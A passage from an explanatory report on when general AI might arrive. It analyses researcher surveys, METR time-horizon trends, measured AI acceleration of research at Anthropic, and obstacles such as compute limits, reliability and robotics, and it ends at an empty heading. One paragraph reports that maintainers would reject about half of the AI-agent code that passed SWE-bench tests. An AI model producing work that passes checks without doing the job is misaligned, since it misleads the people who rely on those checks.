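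The choice between a mean and a median has a larger effect. Using the mean, as AI Impacts does, lets a confident minority pull the result up or down. In the fixed-years format, the mean chance of FAOL within 50 years was 25%, while the median was 10%. Most respondents' curves are close to 100% by 2500, but a minority's remain low enough to keep the mean below 80% until 2843.

Averaging the years would be worse, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The mean estimate of the time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Adamczewski prefers the median of the probabilities, mostly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or dates. He has very low confidence that using the median improves on AI Impacts' choice.

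He has more confidence in a bigger change, which is to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight. The three treatments of the 2023 answers give these dates:

| Answers used | How combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

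The recalculated FAOL median here is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Adamczewski argues for pooling on the grounds that readers will remember only one date and will otherwise choose the one that suits them. He checked 20 papers that cite the survey, and seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

He is right that this habit makes researchers look more optimistic than they are. But 2073 combines answers from two groups who were answering different questions, so it is unclear what event it refers to. If one wording captures general AI better than the other, pooling the answers makes the forecast worse. It is more useful to report both dates, as AI Impacts does, and the gap between them.

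The pooled forecast also combines very different individual answers. The middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. Respondents seem only partly aware of this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

### The dispute over LEAP's 2030 scenarios

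Wording was also a problem in LEAP's question about 2030, which asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match. *Introducing LEAP* reports average answers of 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can make a three-minute song as good as a record label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected much less had no lower option. Calling the scenario "slow" could also have made this much progress seem like the minimum to expect.

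A member of the research team replied, in a personal capacity, that people were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Choosing the best match gave everyone an answer, but it didn't remove the influence of the label. The 28% also combines people who expected the slow scenario with people who expected almost no progress, so it isn't the chance that AI will have those abilities by 2030.

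The other objection was to asking for a share of panelists instead of a probability. One panelist might be certain that opinion will be split in 2030, with 23% choosing "rapid". Another might expect the panel to be unanimous and see a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid". Both could write 23%, although only the first is sure that "rapid" will be a minority view. The Forecasting Research Institute used this format because it lets researchers reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. Its correction in December 2025 fixed how the report and the announcement described the result, but it couldn't recover the probabilities because nobody had asked for them. In its 2026 survey, the Institute asked for timelines for the rapid scenario instead.

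### What survives a change of wording

The answers don't support a single arrival year, and even the chance of arrival by 2051 varies widely within the 2023 survey. The median respondent who answered about HLMI in the fixed-probabilities format gave it about a 60% chance by then, based on linear interpolation between the answers. The median respondent who answered about FAOL gave it no more than 10% in either format. The low chance of FAOL is the steadier result because it stays well below 50% under both formats and both ways of averaging.

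The direction of change since 2022 is much more reliable. The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier in the 2023 round and again in the 2024 round, and chance alone would rarely produce either of the 2023 shifts. In 2023, researchers also gave earlier dates for all four occupations they forecast. Even the question format that gave the later dates that year put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

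The expected wait fell by very different numbers of years for the two questions, but by similar proportions. AI Impacts described the fall between 2022 and 2023 as one to five decades. The wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation of labor (FAOL) fell from 142 to 93, both by about a third. By the 2024 round, the HLMI wait had fallen by a further quarter and the FAOL wait by a further fifth.

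Before 2022, the FAOL date moved later while the HLMI date moved slightly earlier. From 2016 to 2023, the raw answers shifted toward earlier dates. In 2016, the median respondent in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* put the 10%, 50% and 90% chances of FAOL at 50, 100 and 200 years away. The 2023 medians in the same format were 40, 70 and 100 years. On the averaged curve, however, the date for a 10% chance of FAOL moved later over those seven years, so the evidence for a steady trend toward earlier dates comes mainly from the three rounds since 2022.

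## What do measured trends in AI suggest about the next 25 years?

Survey answers about 2051 change with the wording of the question. Measurements of what AI systems can do avoid that problem, but they depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by the testing nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

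### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary AI tests rarely show long trends, because models go from failing a test to acing it within a few years, and the next test has a different scale. METR avoided this problem by ranking tasks by how long people take to do them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original set of tasks. The easiest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest were research engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

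METR runs a model on all the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For the preview of Anthropic's Mythos that METR tested in March 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was just over three hours. These figures measure how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish a 16-hour task much faster.

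By early 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Mythos figure is a lower bound for the same reason. In November, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

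Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the update's main results, citing the news site The Information. Models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. The work-week figure is approximate, partly because METR had to estimate how long people would need for the added tasks.

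### From 16 hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or 125 times the 16 hours that METR measured for Mythos. Seven doublings multiply a number by 128, so a model with a one-year horizon is about seven doublings away from the Mythos preview. The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Horizon reaches a work-year |
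|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 years | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | 4.1 years | Spring 2030 |
| 2 years | 14 years | 2040 |
| 3.7 years | 26 years | About the end of 2051 |

A doubling time of four months is close to the recent pace, and METR's original study found one of seven months. Starting instead from Astra's 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months also gives a date in 2028.

The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the tenfold annual growth, gave a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as its best guess, though METR's November figures show no sign of one yet. But a moderate slowdown would make little difference to the 25-year window. Doublings would have to take more than 3.7 years each, about twelve times as long as now, to delay work-year tasks past 2051. The trend could also stop altogether, for example if companies run short of chips or electricity.

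### Why a working year of software is not general AI

Second Thoughts criticizes many readers for taking METR's original study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although the study contains little about AGI. The extrapolation above has the same limits, because a model with a one-year horizon could still fall well short of every definition of general AI that forecasters use.

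The tasks mostly involve software. METR analyzed nine further benchmarks to see whether other fields follow the same trend, covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. According to METR's *Featured Research*, horizons in these fields have generally grown at rates similar to the original seven-month doubling. However, a field can improve at the same rate as software and still be far behind. If robots' horizons were a thousandth as long as software agents', they would be ten doublings behind, or nearly six years at seven months each.

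The tasks are also easy to score. Companies train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes the results of METR's November update, which included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

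Even in software, passing an automatic test is a lower standard than doing the job. METR's *Notes* includes a study of code that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

Finally, a 50% horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Few employers would give a year-long project to a model with that failure rate, especially if it took weeks to find out whether it had failed. The Mythos horizon was about five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, a difference of a little over two doublings, or about nine months at the recent pace. Many jobs need a success rate much higher than 80%, and the horizon at 99% could be far shorter still.

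### How AI could speed up AI research

These trends could also accelerate, because AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones. Better models could speed up that work, which would produce still better models sooner. The strength of this feedback depends on how much of the work AI speeds up.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that AI makes engineering at the leading AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the human work in AI research, and researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Faster engineering therefore speeds up algorithmic progress (better methods of building and training models) by a smaller factor. Algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress, and most of the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

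The last step is a weighted average. Suppose that algorithmic progress makes up 70% of overall progress, and that AI makes algorithms improve 1.25 times as fast while everything else continues at the old pace. Overall progress is then 0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 = 1.175 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast.

AI research done by AI would keep accelerating only if each new model sped up research by more than the shrinking supply of easy improvements slowed it down. Economists disagree about whether this would happen. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could produce many years of progress in months.

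The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built a model that turns this reasoning into dates. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model reached a date in four steps:

1. It uses METR's horizons to estimate how capability rises with effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.
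2. It assumes how long a horizon an automated coder would need and works out the effective compute required.
3. It projects the growth of effective compute, including the extra growth that comes from AI's own help with research.
4. The date is the point at which the projection reaches the requirement.

The model then projects how automated coding, and later automated research judgment, speeds up further progress. The horizon an automated coder needs matters a great deal, because nobody knows whether it is a month, a year or a century. By mid-2026 the project had improved its modeling and evidence, and its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

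In February 2026, before METR had seen Anthropic's internal data, METR researcher Thomas Kwa made a simpler forecasting model with only eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. An AI that could do all AI research would still not be general AI, but it could help general AI arrive sooner by working on the missing abilities.

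### Measuring the speed-up

People who use AI tend to report large gains, but METR has reasons to doubt they are that large. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, some of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates are also compatible with AI having no effect. The second trial may have missed the largest gains, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were less likely to be included.

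Survey estimates are higher. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Output can be misleading too. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies each researcher's effective output more than doubled. If coding filled half of a researcher's day and every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers now use code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code has little value. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree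 with him.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast AI progress is moving at a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks ending in late October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company. These staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

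METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The report's overall conclusion is a judgment based on more than this calculation. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. As quoted in the newsletter thezvi, METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

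The estimate depends on the method of analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

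METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a much smaller speedup, of 1.15 to 1.2 times. But METR considers the 80% very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that increases in spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

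Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to verify but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

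Anthropic doesn't seem to have pushed METR toward a more dramatic result than Anthropic's own. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also saw the private version, said the public one understated the acceleration. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

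The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

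### Naam's evidence from real work

Technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmark trends are badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks their own staff gave to AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

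Estimates from benchmark scores are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR uses generally skilled programmers for comparison, and a specialist who knows the field might finish the same task up to ten times as fast. Even if that explained a factor of ten, a gap of three or four times would remain, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

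He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In that scenario, AI would by now be completing software tasks that take people months, but METR's figure is only about a work week, even on benchmark tasks.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures for how often agents succeeded without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

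Drawing an S-shaped curve through the two points for each month gives rough horizons at both success rates:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% row lies well outside the range of the data, though its October value happens to match Naam's. Still, the pattern explains much of the disagreement. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones. The progress on long tasks is a great help to a researcher who can check the work and try again, but replacing the researcher requires agents that are dependable on short tasks.

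This also makes Naam's evidence compatible with what Anthropic staff told METR, which is that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and not by working alone. An assistant that fails often can still save a lot of time. OpenAI's results also vary by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing software for running finished models.

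Naam's figures are a stronger argument against 2028 than against 2051. Going from 16-minute tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, or about a work-year, at 80% success takes about 13 doublings. At 19 months each, that would take about 20 years, until around 2047. The doubling time would have to exceed about two years to push the date past 2051. This leaves much less room for a slowdown than METR's figures do. Being able to complete work-year-long research tasks at an AI company would also still not amount to general AI.

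Revenue is another sign of usefulness outside benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Customers evidently find the models more useful than a 16-minute horizon might suggest. But growth in the total has sped up largely because Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, now makes up more of it. The figures therefore don't show that AI itself is improving faster.

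### What would tell the two readings apart

OpenAI's data could settle much of the dispute by October 2028. By then, its 80% horizon will have grown from 16 minutes to about 17 hours if it starts doubling every four months, but only to about 40 minutes if it keeps doubling every 19 months. The comparison would be fair only if staff kept giving agents similar work. People tend to hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

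The acceleration at Anthropic should also show up in outside measurements. Naam notes that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five points on the Epoch index. If that pattern continues and the index rises twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time should fall from about four months to two. METR's November figure for public models is 3.6 months. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but METR can test them or their successors once they are public, probably within a year or two. If the doubling time is still near four months in 2028, the speed-up was probably temporary, specific to Anthropic or partly a product of the index.

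Tasks that need judgment are a more important test for general AI than tasks with checkable answers. METR can keep asking models to design evaluations and have its staff rate the results. If models come to complete checkable tasks that take people months, but their evaluation designs remain useless, Naam will have been right to distinguish benchmarks from real work. If METR's staff begin to use the designs, models will be doing part of the research that has so far needed people.

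## What could keep general AI from arriving by 2051?

Only an obstacle that delays general AI by decades would keep it from arriving by 2051. Someone who expects general AI in 2035 could add five years for a chip shortage and another five for developing better memory, and still expect it by 2045.

In *My AI Opinions*, blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His reasons for a later date include weak memory, a world shortage of computing power around 2028 and the chance that AI "hits some kind of wall". But he names no technical obstacle when he explains the remaining 25%, which falls after 2045. He says that he might be wrong and that some smart people disagree with him.

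### Abilities that current systems lack

A new employee makes mistakes, gets corrected, and after six months knows the clients and the unwritten rules. A language model can keep notes and reread them, but it doesn't improve with experience as a person does. Its knowledge is stored in billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that normally stay fixed while customers use it. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, in 2025 a panel of 24 researchers listed continuous learning among the basic gaps in current systems, along with long-term planning, causal reasoning and memory for particular events.

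Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network trained on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, and they still have no general solution. Developers work around this by teaching models job skills in advance. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to build simulated workplaces where models can practice work as specific as cross-border leveraged buyouts. If every part of the economy needs its own simulator, models could take a long time to learn the last occupations.

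Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games weakens the claim that a fixed model can't pick up new rules. The score depended on software that preserved Astra's reasoning between steps, with no change to the model itself. Notes like these may be enough for office work too, but an office has far more unwritten rules than a game.

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has another reply, though he spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning makes AI less useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. Yet he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will become good enough at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In *The avalanche that hit math is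 coming for AI development*, he writes that earlier in 2026 he would have said at least "the better part of a decade". Even then, he thought poor learning would delay it by years.

Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, objects that AI can improve itself only if it has a measure of success, and that most of the work of improving it lies in defining a measure it can't exploit. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new game. METR found that its staff had no use for the tests that models designed, which supports Wu's view for now. If she is right, people will have to define the measures themselves, but they have 25 years to do so.

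Reliability is another problem, because even a small error rate makes a mistake likely over a long job. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right will complete a 1,000-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. A small improvement makes a large difference, since at 99.99% the agent completes 90% of such jobs without a mistake. Agents can also catch some of their own mistakes.

Real work is harder to simulate than a list of steps. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reviews attempts to measure the difference, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He recorded this in July 2026, before Astra's release, but most of the gains since then have also been on clean tasks. Even at the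 slow rate of improvement in reliability implied by OpenAI's data, AI would be able to do year-long research tasks by the late 2040s. A longer delay would require progress on reliability to slow further.

Physical skill is more likely to delay general AI by decades, though only under definitions that include it. Robots can't learn touch and balance from text, and practice in the physical world is slow and breaks things. AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across many tasks. It adds that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles", but it gives no date.

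*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. His median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu said they expected AGI to take another three decades. Full automation and AGI may not be exactly the same event, but Erdil was among the best-known defenders of late dates, and his median is now well before 2051.

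A robot that can fold laundry is still far from being able to do plumbing. If AI mastered office work in 2038 and robots needed another 15 years to match skilled tradespeople, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive after 2051, while the LEAP panel's version of AGI would arrive 13 years before then.

### Whether current methods can get there

Some researchers think the gaps result from a deeper fault in the whole approach. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up large language models would not by itself produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Later that year, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the models a "dead end".

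Most of the researchers who answered AAAI's survey agreed with LeCun. The survey accompanied the panel's report and had 475 respondents, 67% in academia and 53% in North America. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. More than 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would use explicit rules and logic as well as patterns learned from data.

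The 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on robots. The question also didn't ask about dates, which is a larger problem for anyone who uses the result to argue for a late one. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024, while the AAAI panel was still at work, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. The simplest way to reconcile the two surveys is to suppose that many researchers expect someone to find better methods within a couple of decades.

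That expectation is reasonable, given how quickly methods have changed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and models trained to reason at length before answering appeared in 2024. Progress may not require more ideas on that scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, attributes most gains in the efficiency of AI methods to many small changes rather than to breakthroughs like the transformer.

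The industry could also be pursuing the wrong approach, with language models absorbing the money and talent that better ideas need. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said in 2024 that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Even the upper end of that estimate is less than half of the 25-year window.

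Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works independently, has changed his mind in public. In October 2025 he said that AGI was about a decade away, which would put it around 2035. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* recounts that he compared AI agents to interns who mostly couldn't do the job because they lacked intelligence and context. He called his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, according to Fortune (2025).

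Two months later, he decided that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", The Decoder reports. By March, he had told an interviewer that he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026, he wrote that a few people with the best systems could do years of expert work in weeks, while most professionals still saw only a modest benefit. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that he also worried that people can't check so much output. He gave no new date for AGI. His reversal is strong evidence about programming but weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

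Results from 2026 are strong evidence against one version of the methods objection, which is that language models only recombine what they have read. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts. LeCun's claim about scaling alone is harder to refute, because the developers of these systems also used reinforcement learning and gave them software tools. Even if LeCun is right, a descendant of today's systems could still become general AI.

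### When chips, power, data and money stop growing

AI has improved partly because developers keep using much more computing power, and this can't continue at the same pace for 25 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute.

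Growth in spending will slow first. An industry that spent 0.1% of the world's output on hardware and multiplied its spending by 2.5 every year would need all of the world's output within eight years. Power plants and chip factories also take years to build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded in a 2024 study that training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity among the tightest limits. Good text is also limited, although developers can generate training data by having models practice in simulations.

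More computing power also buys less than it seems to. Philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that, under the early scaling laws for language models, halving a model's prediction error takes about a million times as much computation. Small drops in error have often brought large gains in ability, so this is not a million times the cost for half the benefit. But it makes a million-fold increase a useful yardstick for the next stretch of progress. The time needed for that increase depends on which factors keep growing:

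| What keeps improving | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms, as now | 10 times | 6 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with flat spending | 4 times | 10 |
| Hardware as now, algorithms at half their current rate, flat spending | 2.25 times | 17 |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 34 |

The first two rows use Genewein and colleagues' rounded figures, and in the third, algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3. A spending freeze alone delays general AI by only four years. The delay reaches decades only if algorithms also nearly stop improving, which could happen because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. Alexander lists this among his reasons for a later date. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Garicano and Imas find that each unit of AI progress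 has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up the search for ideas.

The most plausible technical reason general AI might not arrive by 2051 is that spending levels off around 2030, algorithmic progress slows with it, and the systems that exist by then still can't learn on the job or do manual work. Nobody knows how much more compute general AI needs, so a million-fold increase might be too little. Genewein and colleagues think current methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade, or may continue without major obstacles at least until then.

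Price alone is a much smaller obstacle. They estimate that the cost of running a given model would fall fourfold a year even with flat investment. At that rate, a system that costs ten times the salary of the worker it replaces would match that salary in under two years.

### War and economic collapse

The HLMI forecasts exclude war and economic collapse, either of which could push general AI past 2051. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war there could stop production for years. Sarma and colleagues give a Taiwan conflict as an example of an event governments should plan for even if they think it unlikely. But existing chips would keep working, engineers elsewhere would still know how to make more, and governments at war might spend more on AI. Only something like a large nuclear war would be likely to delay general AI by decades.

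Suppose, for illustration, that such a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and that general AI would otherwise have a 60% chance of arriving by 2051, spread evenly over the 25 years. The chance of a catastrophe over that period is about 12%, but many of those catastrophes would come after general AI had already arrived, so the chance of arrival by 2051 falls only from 60% to about 56%.

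A financial crash is much more likely and would do less lasting damage. AI has been through several "winters", when investors and governments cut funding after researchers had promised too much. The best-known began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and each lasted several years. A crash in 2028 would leave behind data centers, published methods and millions of paying users, so recovery would probably take years, not decades. Governments could also agree to stop development, and the halt could last as long as their agreement did.

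### The argument from base rates

The argument from base rates considers only how long people have tried and failed to build general AI, not the particular obstacles discussed so far. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from only a record of past trials. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

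AI became a research field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, 70 failures give a 25/96, or about 26%, chance of success in the next 25 years. But modern AI arguably began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet easily won an image recognition contest. Counting from then gives 14 failures and a chance of 25/40, or about 63%.

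The history of AI isn't enough to choose between the two starting years, because the choice depends on whether the research of the 1960s counts as an attempt at the same thing. Laplace's rule also begins from a strange assumption. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 96% chance within 25 years. Someone who applied it at Dartmouth would have been almost certain of general AI by 1981. The lower figure of 26% comes from correcting that high starting estimate with 70 years of failure, and counting from 2012 removes most of the correction.

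Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to repair the method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He replaced the 50% chance in the first year with something more realistic, based on how often other ambitious research efforts succeed, such as attempts to prove mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. If the first-year chance is 1/*k*, the formula becomes *m*/(*k* − 1 + *n* + *m*). Applied to the next 25 years, it gives these results:

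| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

The starting year now matters much less, but the forecast still depends heavily on the first-year chance, which takes judgment to choose. Davidson also questioned whether each calendar year should count as one trial, since AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1960. In other versions, he counted each 1% increase in total research effort or computing power as a trial. Years of faster growth then contain more trials, so a slowdown in spending would lower the forecast, as it should. Combining the versions, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

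Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI had come to human ability. His model of repeated trials therefore counts 2026 as just another failure, however much AI has improved. The base rate is a sensible starting point, but what AI systems can do should then change the estimate. If some evidence were ten times as likely in a world where general AI arrives by 2051 as in one where it doesn't, it would raise Davidson's central estimate for the next 25 years from 6% to about 40%, close to the estimate for LEAP's experts. The same evidence would raise a starting estimate of 13% to about 60%. The factor of ten is only an example, but someone who accepts Davidson's range and still gives general AI a 90% chance by 2051 needs far stronger evidence.

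## How accurate have forecasts over decades been?

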